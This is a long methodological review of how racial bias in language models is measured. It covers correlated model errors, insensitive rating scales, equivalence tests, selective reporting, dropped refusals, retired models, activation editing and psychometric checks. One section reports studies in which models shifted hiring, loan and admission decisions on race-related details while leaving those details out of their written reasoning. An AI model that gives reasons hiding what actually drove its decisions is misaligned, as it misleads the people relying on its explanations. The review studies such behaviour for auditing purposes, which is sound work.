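In Young and Matthews's study, 15 of 17 model setups rated Black patients' pain higher than white patients' when the prompt stated race, typically by about 0.03 points. If each setup were a separate coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.2 percent of the time.

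But the setups were not independent. Some were the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, all were tested on the same cases, and many models are trained on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and more so when they are accurate or share characteristics. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used the same formula as the design effect to show that nine LLM judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391, were equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, 17 setups would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and even three fair coins all land the same way a quarter of the time.

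A gap that runs in the same direction across models can be real even if it isn't significant in any one of them. Suppose ten models each show a gap of 1 point with a standard error of 1, so that none of the gaps is significant. If the errors are independent, the average gap has a standard error of only 0.32 and is clearly significant. But if the errors come from the names used to test all ten models, averaging doesn't remove them. This is one reason to be careful with Törnberg's finding that Black names raised hireability in all 19 models but significantly in none. The direction may be right, but the 19 results are not independent confirmations of it.

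### When finding no gap shows little

In the same pain study, Meta's llama3.2 gave each of the six cases a fixed rating whoever the patient was, so every name had the same average rating, 7.33. This is equal treatment on the researchers' whole-number scale, but such a scale can hide a small preference. A model that favored 7.1 for one patient and 7.3 for another would give both a 7.

An earlier version of the test was even less informative. It included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Young and Matthews removed the rating because a copied number can't show how a model judges pain.

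Bias can also be hard to detect when scores are already near the top of the scale. In nine of the 17 setups tested on a larger set of cases, the model offered white men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time. If a model offers one to 97 percent of white patients, a preference for Black patients can raise their rate at most 3 percentage points above that. A preference against them could still show up, but only if it were strong enough to turn offers into refusals.

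In the police-dispatch study, models assigned each emergency call to one of five priority levels. Six of the 15 scenarios showed almost no gap between versions. All six described violence in progress, and the models gave them the second-highest level. There was little room to go higher, because the top level is reserved for emergencies that need specialists and makes up less than 0.01 percent of real calls. Only two of the six scenarios concerned race. The result suggests that race would not change the priority of such calls, but the models may still have taken it into account.

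Race had measurable effects in two of the other three race scenarios, in opposite directions. In English, describing a man harassing people outside a bar as Black raised the priority by 0.116 levels. When a caller had been followed home, the same description lowered it by 0.220. The study's overall measure of racial bias in English, 0.109, averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their directions, so chance differences always push it up. Averaging the gaps with their directions included gives about −0.03 across the five scenarios.

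Vohra and Ravikiran found a different kind of insensitive test. When they asked models to rank four copies of an application that differed only in the names, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. A tie is sensible when applications are otherwise identical, but employers choose between people with different records.

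### What the library study could detect

*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* had six LLMs answer emails to a university library. The researchers then trained classifiers to guess the sender's race from the reply. With six groups of equal size, a random guess would be right 16.67 percent of the time. Accuracy was significantly higher than that in only one of the 18 main tests, at 18.60 percent, and no single word explained the difference. The researchers concluded that they had no compelling evidence of a racial difference.

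This makes large differences in wording unlikely, but the test could have missed smaller ones. The researchers signaled race mainly through surnames and assigned each sender a race at random, in proportion to the census figures for that surname. A sender called John Wang could therefore count as white. If a model treated Wang differently from other names, the classifier would still have trouble linking the replies to the assigned races. The classifier also used at most 120 common words per model, so it couldn't measure whether the answers were correct.

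The correction for multiple tests is unclear too. The researchers describe 36 comparisons but divide the significance threshold of 0.05 by 18, giving 0.0028. Dividing by 36 would give 0.0014.

### Showing that a gap is small

A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no gap or that the study was too small to detect one. An equivalence test distinguishes between these possibilities. The researcher first decides how large a gap would matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval, usually 90 percent, falls below that size.

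Young and Matthews set the limit at one point on the pain scale, half the change that counts as clinically important. Every difference in pain ratings passed, and on the larger set of 50 cases, 237 of 238 also passed with a limit of a quarter point. The opioid results were less certain, and the six-case experiment could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. On the 50 cases, most differences in opioid offers were within 10 points, but only 170 of 238 passed with a limit of 5. A gap of more than 5 points in who is offered pain relief could matter to patients.

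Equivalence tests don't fix an insensitive scale, since a model that always writes 7 will pass any of them. Researchers can check an analysis by planting a gap of known size in the results and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings and recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50. For a planted gap of 0.10, they recovered 0.08 with an interval that included zero, so the study could miss gaps of that size. This method tests only the analysis. To test the scale, an auditor could change something that should matter a little, such as a year of work experience, and check that the score moves.

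Vohra and Ravikiran also collected more data on hiring after seeing their first results. The added data ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as 0.067 places, the largest racial penalty in an earlier study of charitable aid. A penalty of that size remains possible in lending and triage.

Very large studies can make even small gaps statistically significant, such as the 0.37-point gap that Gao and colleagues found with more than 24,000 pairs of applications per model.

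### When the analysis decides the answer

In *From Minds to Models*, Guidetti and Ryan (2026) put 14 questions, such as "Describe a brave leader," to three older versions of ChatGPT. Each question had nine wordings, eight of which named a racial or ethnic group. A program scored the sentiment of the 378 answers from −1 to 1. The standard test found a small difference between wordings (*p* = 0.042).

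The scores were unevenly spread, with neutral answers all at zero, so the researchers repeated the test on ranks. This replaces each score with its position from lowest to highest, so that −0.9, 0 and 0.95 become 1, 2 and 3. The difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.145). The two results are compatible, but evidence that depends on whether the test uses scores or ranks is weak. Both tests also treated the answers as independent, even though they came from the same 14 questions. Guidetti and Ryan say that correcting for this could move the result in either direction.

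In a separate test of one pair of versions, answers about European people were more positive than answers about Indigenous Australian people (*p* = 0.005). The pair was chosen from 36 possible pairs after the data had been seen. Multiplying 0.005 by 36 to correct for this selection gives 0.18, which is not significant.

Guidetti and Ryan reported all of this openly. A team that published only the first test, or only that pair, could have announced that ChatGPT was racially biased. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that such selective reporting is easy in LLM experiments, because researchers can quickly try many prompts, settings and ways of reading the answers. If no real gap exists, someone who tries ten independent analyses has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant result.

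Choices that look too minor to mention can change a result. In an early version of Young and Matthews's analysis, adding another model lowered one *p*-value from 0.064 to 0.044, even though the data behind it hadn't changed, because the test used random numbers and the extra model changed which ones it drew. In a side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran seemed to find that rewording the instructions shifted results against Black names by 0.32 points, but the Black names in the subset they used happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect was −0.01.

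Registering the main test in advance limits this freedom. Vohra and Ravikiran registered theirs before collecting data. The other two teams did not preregister their studies, and Young and Matthews finalized their hypotheses after seeing the results of their first experiment.

Selection can also happen between studies if journals or researchers favor striking results. No published test for this seems to exist in research on racial bias in language systems. In a neighboring field, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reported mixed results. In one test, small studies tended to report different effects from large ones, a possible sign of missing studies, while another test detected no missing studies. Null results on racial bias do get published, as this section shows, but nobody knows how many go unpublished.

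### Answers that go missing

Many bias audits drop refusals, such as "I can't assist with that request," before scoring. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, show how this can hide unequal treatment. They asked three models about people with mental health conditions who were either American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On a second set, about decisions such as housing assistance, it refused 58 prompts about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models refused none.

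Putting the refusals back didn't solve the problem. Most of the seven scoring methods either rated a polite refusal as unbiased or flagged nearly everything. On one measure, restoring the refusals made the model look less biased against the group it refused more often. A list of hateful words flagged every refusal, but only because it contained "can," which the program found in "can't."

Even a count of refusals can be wrong. The first version of the search missed 20 refusals in the second set, all about North Koreans, because they used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Missing them reduced the ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the bias scores. Their study is about nationality, but the same check would work for race.

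### Models that change or disappear

Another team can check a result only if it can still use the same model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models in September 2025 by having them decide whether to invest in startups whose founders had different names and universities. A year later, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias on identical prompts had changed significantly. The main bias, which favored graduates of elite universities rather than a racial group, had shrunk by about a fifth. New York City requires bias audits of AI hiring tools and accepts a result for up to a year.

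Such losses are common. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models named in one study were no longer available by August 2026. Researchers can keep copies of open models, but results can also depend on how they run them. Young and Matthews ran the same version of Gemma on their own computer and through an online service. The online copy recommended the higher opioid dose 23 to 25 percentage points more often, perhaps because the service stored the model's numbers more precisely or formatted prompts differently.

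### What another team needs

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to report the model version, its settings and the date of the study. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) adds the exact prompts, the program that reads the answers, and the list of items in any subset. Without the prompts, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the model or the wording. For a study of racial bias, the problems above suggest a few more items:

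- every name, text and case, with the number of separate ones for each group
- every response, with refusals and unusable answers counted by group
- every comparison the researchers ran, and which ones they had planned
- how often answers change when the prompt stays the same
- the smallest gap the study could have detected

Guidetti and Ryan published their prompts but did not keep the dates or exact model versions, and they share the responses only on request. It is unclear how typical this is. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) checked what software-engineering studies reported about their models and reran some of them, but no similar count seems to exist for studies of racial bias. Cost is rarely a good excuse for leaving the data out. Young and Matthews published all 58,080 responses, and the paid ones cost $14.68 in total.

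## Do newer study designs close the gaps?

Publishing every name, prompt and response lets other researchers find a study's weaknesses, but it doesn't remove them. Some newer studies change the design. They test models on requests from real users, add realistic detail to the prompt, look for biases that researchers hadn't thought to test for, or check a measure the way psychologists check a questionnaire.

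### Real requests with changed names

Researchers wrote most of the texts in the tests described so far, so the results may not hold for what people actually ask. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used real users' prompts from OpenAI's own data. They took 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers, kept only the first message of each conversation, and generated new answers as if the user had a different first name. The names suggested a man or a woman from one of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). The model received each name the way ChatGPT normally does, from its stored memories or from a profile that the user writes. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15 percent of chats.

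GPT-4o then judged whether each pair of answers showed a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. One such pair could be chance, so the researchers computed

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

Suppose a model suggests an education project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse, so the net rate is zero.

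The best-known results cover only gender. In a random sample of chats, the net rate was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was highest for requests to write a story, where it exceeded 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 19 sets of prompts, the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Eloundou and colleagues don't report the same comparison for race.

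Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, except in travel, where the model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The quality of the answers, including their accuracy, did not differ significantly by race. A search for style differences found small ones for Asian and Hispanic names and none for Black names. For example, GPT-4o chose the Asian-named user's answer as more formal in 50.9 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

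These results depend on the judge. In early trials, the researchers gave GPT-4o the group that received each answer, and it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often doing so again after they swapped the groups. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups and having GPT-4o work out which answer a stereotype would assign to which user. They also compared its ratings with people's. The table shows the correlations for GPT-4o and another judge they tried.

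| Stereotypes compared | GPT-4o and people | Llama 3.1 405B and people |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Eloundou and colleagues conclude that other models did not agree with people substantially more than GPT-4o did. That holds for the first three rows, but for Hispanic names Llama's correlation was twice GPT-4o's. The measured rate of stereotypes about Hispanic users may therefore be low partly because GPT-4o didn't recognize some of them.

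This design largely solves the problem of artificial questions, but it changes only the name. A prompt written by a white subscriber keeps that person's topic and way of writing even when the researchers attach a Black name. They also filtered out the few prompts and answers that implied a race. The Rufus audit, by contrast, varied the dialect but used only a small set of sample questions.

### Whether short tests predict realistic ones

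Few researchers can get a million private prompts, but they wouldn't need them if short artificial tests predicted how models behave in realistic tasks. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests do this for stereotypes about gender and jobs, using nine LLMs and 40 occupations. In the short test, a model continues a phrase such as "accountant is," and the researchers compare the probabilities of male and female words. In the realistic tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary customer, or a paragraph for someone learning English.

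They gave each task three scores. If *m* is the male share for an occupation and *f* the female share, the first two are

neutrality = average of |*m* − *f*|

skew = average of (*m* − *f*)

The third, the stereotype score, is the share that matches the occupation's majority gender minus the share that doesn't, averaged across occupations. Suppose 90 percent of a model's stories about nurses feature women and 90 percent of its stories about engineers feature men. Neutrality is 0.8, skew is 0 and the stereotype score is 0.8. If 90 percent of the stories in both sets featured men, neutrality would still be 0.8, but skew would be 0.8 and the stereotype score would be 0.

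Scores on the short test did not correlate significantly with scores on the realistic tests. Using the short test to choose the least biased model worked no better than choosing at random. An earlier version of the study, *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024), used somewhat different tests and compared three sizes of Llama 2. The middle size looked least biased on all three short tests but was least biased in only two of nine realistic comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance.

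The study by Lum and colleagues covered only nine models. If each counts as one data point, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. It also left out race. Lum and colleagues chose gender and occupation partly to avoid disputes about other categories, and race would be harder to score. They counted pronouns to tell whether a story was about a man or a woman, but a story may never indicate the character's race. Their results show that a short test can fail to predict realistic behavior. The weak agreement between racial bias benchmarks suggests that racial bias tests may have the same problem, but the study doesn't show how often they fail.

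The realistic tasks also mostly gave conflicting results, so an auditor needs a realistic test for each use, not just one to replace the short test. This takes more work and makes models harder to compare.

### Adding an employer to the prompt

An easier fix is to keep the invented test but add details that a real prompt would contain. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had LLMs decide whether to interview applicants whose names suggested they were Black or white. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings, and the main results average over the four. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

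Without these details, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever added context produced a racial gap, the gap favored Black applicants.

The gaps were also hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For that test, they had to use an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted phrases from Meta's careers page that praised diversity and might have encouraged the models to favor Black applicants.

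This is strong evidence that passing a simple name test doesn't guarantee equal treatment in use, but weaker evidence about how large the gaps are in real hiring. The prompts usually lacked the detailed job description a real employer would supply, and adding one might change the gap again. The added details may also change how many people a model accepts. Since a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to favor Black applicants, a gap can grow just because the model has become more selective. Reporting acceptance rates beside the gaps would help separate changes in selectivity from changes in bias.

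The number of prompt versions also grows quickly. Three companies, four instructions against bias, two answer formats and an optional top-10-percent rule make 48 prompts for every résumé. Testing them all is affordable, but someone has to decide which ones resemble what employers use. Actual prompts from hiring software would be a better basis for that decision than a researcher's guess.

### Letting a model suggest the biases

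All these studies test for biases that the researchers already had in mind. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. They were looking for details that affect a model's decisions but that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Their method has five steps:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar ones and pick three from each.
2. Show these 30 to an LLM and ask which details might affect a decision. This LLM doesn't see the tested model's answers.
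3. For each suggestion, have an LLM write two versions of each application, such as one with a Black-sounding name and one with a white-sounding name.
4. Have the tested model accept or reject both versions and explain its reasoning.
5. Report the detail if it shifts decisions in one direction and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

Only decisions that change between the Black and white versions of a résumé provide evidence of a shift. Suppose that, out of 1,000 résumés, a model accepts 50 only in the Black version and 20 only in the white version. The effect is (50 − 20)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. If race made no difference, the 70 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of suggestions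 they tested.

They ran the search on seven models. The table shows the racial and ethnic effects that the models did not mention.

| Task | Models with an effect | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| University admissions | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

All of these effects favored the minority group. The hiring results match those of Karvonen and Marks in direction, but the two sets of results aren't fully independent because both studies used the same résumé dataset.

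The search also found effects that testing with a list of racial names would miss. QwQ-32B favored Spanish-speaking applicants by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two Gemma models favored formal writing in loan applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. If a model treats African American English (AAE) as informal, this preference could hurt Black applicants who write in AAE, even when the model favors Black names.

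To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favor or penalize particular details without saying so. The search found 34 of the 40 unstated biases and got the direction right for each one it found. It also correctly excluded all 40 planted biases that the model stated openly.

Because the search excludes biases that a model states openly, it is a poor measure of racial bias overall. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5 percent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. The search reported no effects for Grok in university admissions, but this reflects how openly Grok discusses race. A stated bias harms rejected applicants as much as a hidden one, so an auditor interested in unequal treatment should keep the search but report both stated and hidden biases.

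The automation also introduces errors. The researchers discarded 42 percent of the suggestions because an LLM judged that the two versions differed in more than the intended detail. Some odd cases still got through, such as an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. The search can also test only what the first LLM suggests, so its coverage depends on that model rather than on a researcher's imagination. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave it to others to judge whether a shift is unfair. A preference for applicants who write good English might be reasonable for some jobs and discriminatory for others.

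### Looking inside the model

A model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the racial or gender signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Some researchers, including Karvonen and Marks, therefore examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

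In open models, they averaged the activations for texts with Black names and for texts with white names. The difference between the two averages gives a direction inside the model, and every new text has a position along it. They then moved every text to the midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original set of activations, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v*·*u* is the text's position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. If white-named texts average 4 and Black-named texts average 2, *b* is 3, and résumés at 2.2 and 3.9 both move to 3.

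After this edit, the racial gap was below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outside auditors.

The edit also worked on a cue other than names. Some résumés had no racial name but listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favored the résumés listing Howard or Morehouse, and an edit built from names reduced that gap. This is some of the better evidence that different signals of race can act through the same part of a model, which comparing outputs couldn't establish. It isn't conclusive, because names also suggest social class and colleges also suggest prestige,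 and a direction built from names may carry some of both.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* found less unified representations of race in three small open models. The researchers trained two sets of probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. The first set learned from hospital notes that stated a patient's race, and the second from notes that only implied it through a language or country. The two sets pointed to partly different units in the models. For Black patients, the first set was linked to words such as "African" and the second to words such as "Haiti" and "Caribbean."

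The researchers then asked the models to guess patients' race from the indirect notes. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 395 of 537 white patients Asian. Reversing the effect of a few units tied to explicit words such as "Asian" corrected about 80 percent of these errors. Units tied to indirect Asian cues were more active in Llama, but changing them corrected fewer errors, so a strong internal signal of race doesn't show that it drives a decision. Stronger edits also damaged the models. At the highest setting, Qwen2.5 gave no usable answer 63 percent of the time.

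Guessing a patient's race is also a very different task from treating the patient, and the researchers did not test whether the same edits would change a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.

### Whether an internal signal needs a definition of race

A direction for race inside a model still depends on how people define race. Researchers find the direction in the model's own numbers, but to do so they use examples that somebody has already sorted into races. If they sort the examples differently, they will get a different direction.

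The hospital notes show how much the examples matter. The indirect probe for white patients was linked mainly to Russia and eastern Europe, because Russian was the language mentioned most often in notes about white patients. That link reflects the patients in one hospital dataset and should not be treated as the model's representation of whiteness. In a second dataset, of toxic statements about minorities, the researchers merged "Chinese" into "Asian" and "Mexican" into "Latino," and included no white group. Karvonen and Marks's direction runs between Black and white names, so it provides little information about other groups.

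Moving everyone to the midpoint also assumes that a fair model treats Black and white people alike. That rule is reasonable for choosing whom to interview, but it could do harm in cases like the cancer prediction model described earlier, which became more accurate for Black patients when it used race.

Internal measurements are more useful for the narrower purpose of checking how a model processes a name. Even when the model declines to guess a person's race, a probe could show whether the name shifted the model's activations. The auditor would still have to decide which groups to train the probe on.

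### Checking measures as psychologists do

None of these designs establishes that a score measures racial bias. In *Designing Psychometric Measures for LLMs*, Benosman (2025) applied psychology's usual checks to three measures. The first was a 20-item questionnaire adapted from a scale of racist attitudes, which included the claim that ethnic minorities demand too much. The second asked the model to match names such as Julia and Latisha with words such as "gentle" and "aggressive." In the third, the model wrote short stories that assigned tasks to characters with names such as Ben and Hakeem.

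Benosman gave ChatGPT 4o 500 different personalities, each combining nine traits, and had every one take all three tests twice. The scores were very stable, with test–retest correlations of 0.855 for the questionnaire and 1.0 and 0.997 for the other two. But scores on different tests were only weakly correlated with one another, at below 0.25.

Random error can't explain such weak agreement. If the questionnaire and the third measure captured exactly the same thing, unreliability alone would reduce their correlation to about

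√(0.855 × 0.997) = 0.92

The measures must be capturing different things, perhaps because racial bias has several forms or because some of the measures are invalid. The wording may also contribute. Benosman changed most references to Black people in the questionnaire to "ethnic minorities" to suit a global chatbot, while the other two tests used names associated with particular groups. The findings are preliminary and come from one model playing many roles, so they don't show whether the measures would rank different models consistently. The high retest scores also prove little, since a model that gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt will easily get them.

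In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should begin earlier, by defining the concept they want to measure. They see evaluating generative AI as a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced with ideas such as democracy and ideology. They adapt a political science framework that separates four levels, shown here for the résumé test.

| Level | Example |
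|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people mean by "racial bias" |
| Systematized concept | Fewer interviews for applicants whose names read as Black than for equally qualified applicants whose names read as white |
| Measurement instruments | The names, résumés, prompts and rule for choosing whom to interview |
| Measurements | A gap of 3 percentage points |

Machine learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third with little explicit definition in between, according to *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument. That fits the finding that most papers on bias never define it. Writing out the second level also lets more people take part. A job applicant or a civil rights lawyer may not be able to criticize a scoring program, but could point out that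 the definition in the table ignores applicants who never reach the screening stage.

Wallach and colleagues show how this works for text that demeans a group. A researcher might define such text by patterns such as comparing people to animals or diseases, and then have annotators count them. A colleague who reads the definition might notice that it leaves out slurs, which is much easier to fix before anyone has labeled 10,000 answers.

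Methods borrowed from psychology have their own problems. Psychologists often use factor analysis to find a few hidden traits that explain many test scores. Kearns found that when researchers apply it to LLMs' scores on ability tests, the main trait often just reflects model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, and people have no equivalent of model size. Anyone applying factor analysis to bias scores would need to check that the resulting "bias factor" wasn't simply general ability.

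### Validating a test when models last for months

Surveying AAE speakers, testing name lists and comparing several measures can take a year, and developers could reasonably object that this is too long. By then, the model may no longer be available, as happened with two of the four models in the audit of startup investments. A rough test done while people still use the model might protect more of them than a careful test finished after they have stopped.

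Much of the work doesn't depend on the model, so researchers can reuse a definition of harm, a set of names that people have rated for race and class, and messages by AAE speakers across several generations of models. Most of the checks they do need to repeat can be automated, such as whether the model recognizes the cues, whether its answers are stable and whether its score moves when it should. Automation can also reduce the cost. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided about a third of the requests they would otherwise have sent by stopping early when a result was already clear or had little chance of becoming significant.

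The reply is only partly right. Wallach and colleagues insist that researchers recheck a measure's validity whenever they use it in a new context, and a new model can make an old test useless, for example by getting nearly every question right. Some checks will always need people. Eloundou and colleagues' judge agreed well with people about gender but poorly about Hispanic stereotypes, which the researchers learned only by asking people. It makes sense to start these checks with systems that affect jobs, loans or medical care, where a misleading result could do the most damage.

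### What privacy keeps out of reach

The most realistic study, by Eloundou and colleagues, is also the hardest to check, because OpenAI can't publish its users' conversations and so nobody outside the company can reproduce the main results. They did publish the instructions needed to simulate a ChatGPT user with a given name, which lets others apply the method to public collections of chats. For privacy reasons, the people who rated answers to check GPT-4o's judgments saw only examples from public chats, so nobody knows how well those judgments match people's on the private ones.

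None of these designs uses the race of real users. Researchers instead attach names, rewrite applications or edit activations. This avoids collecting sensitive data, but it doesn't show whether Black users get worse answers than white users when each group writes about its own concerns in its own words. Testing that requires both conversations and each user's self-reported race, and few researchers have both. Even large datasets can contain very few people from smaller groups. The hospital collection has 17,281 labeled sentences, but only three patients were labeled Native American or Alaska Native, and none Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander.

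Volunteers could share their chats and state their race, although those who agree may differ from other users. A company could instead ask a sample of its users their race and let an outside auditor analyze the answers without removing the data from the company. Estimating race from names would avoid asking anyone, but BIRDiE, the method that did well on North Carolina voters, assumes that names have no link to the outcome apart from race. That assumption is false if a chatbot responds to users' names.
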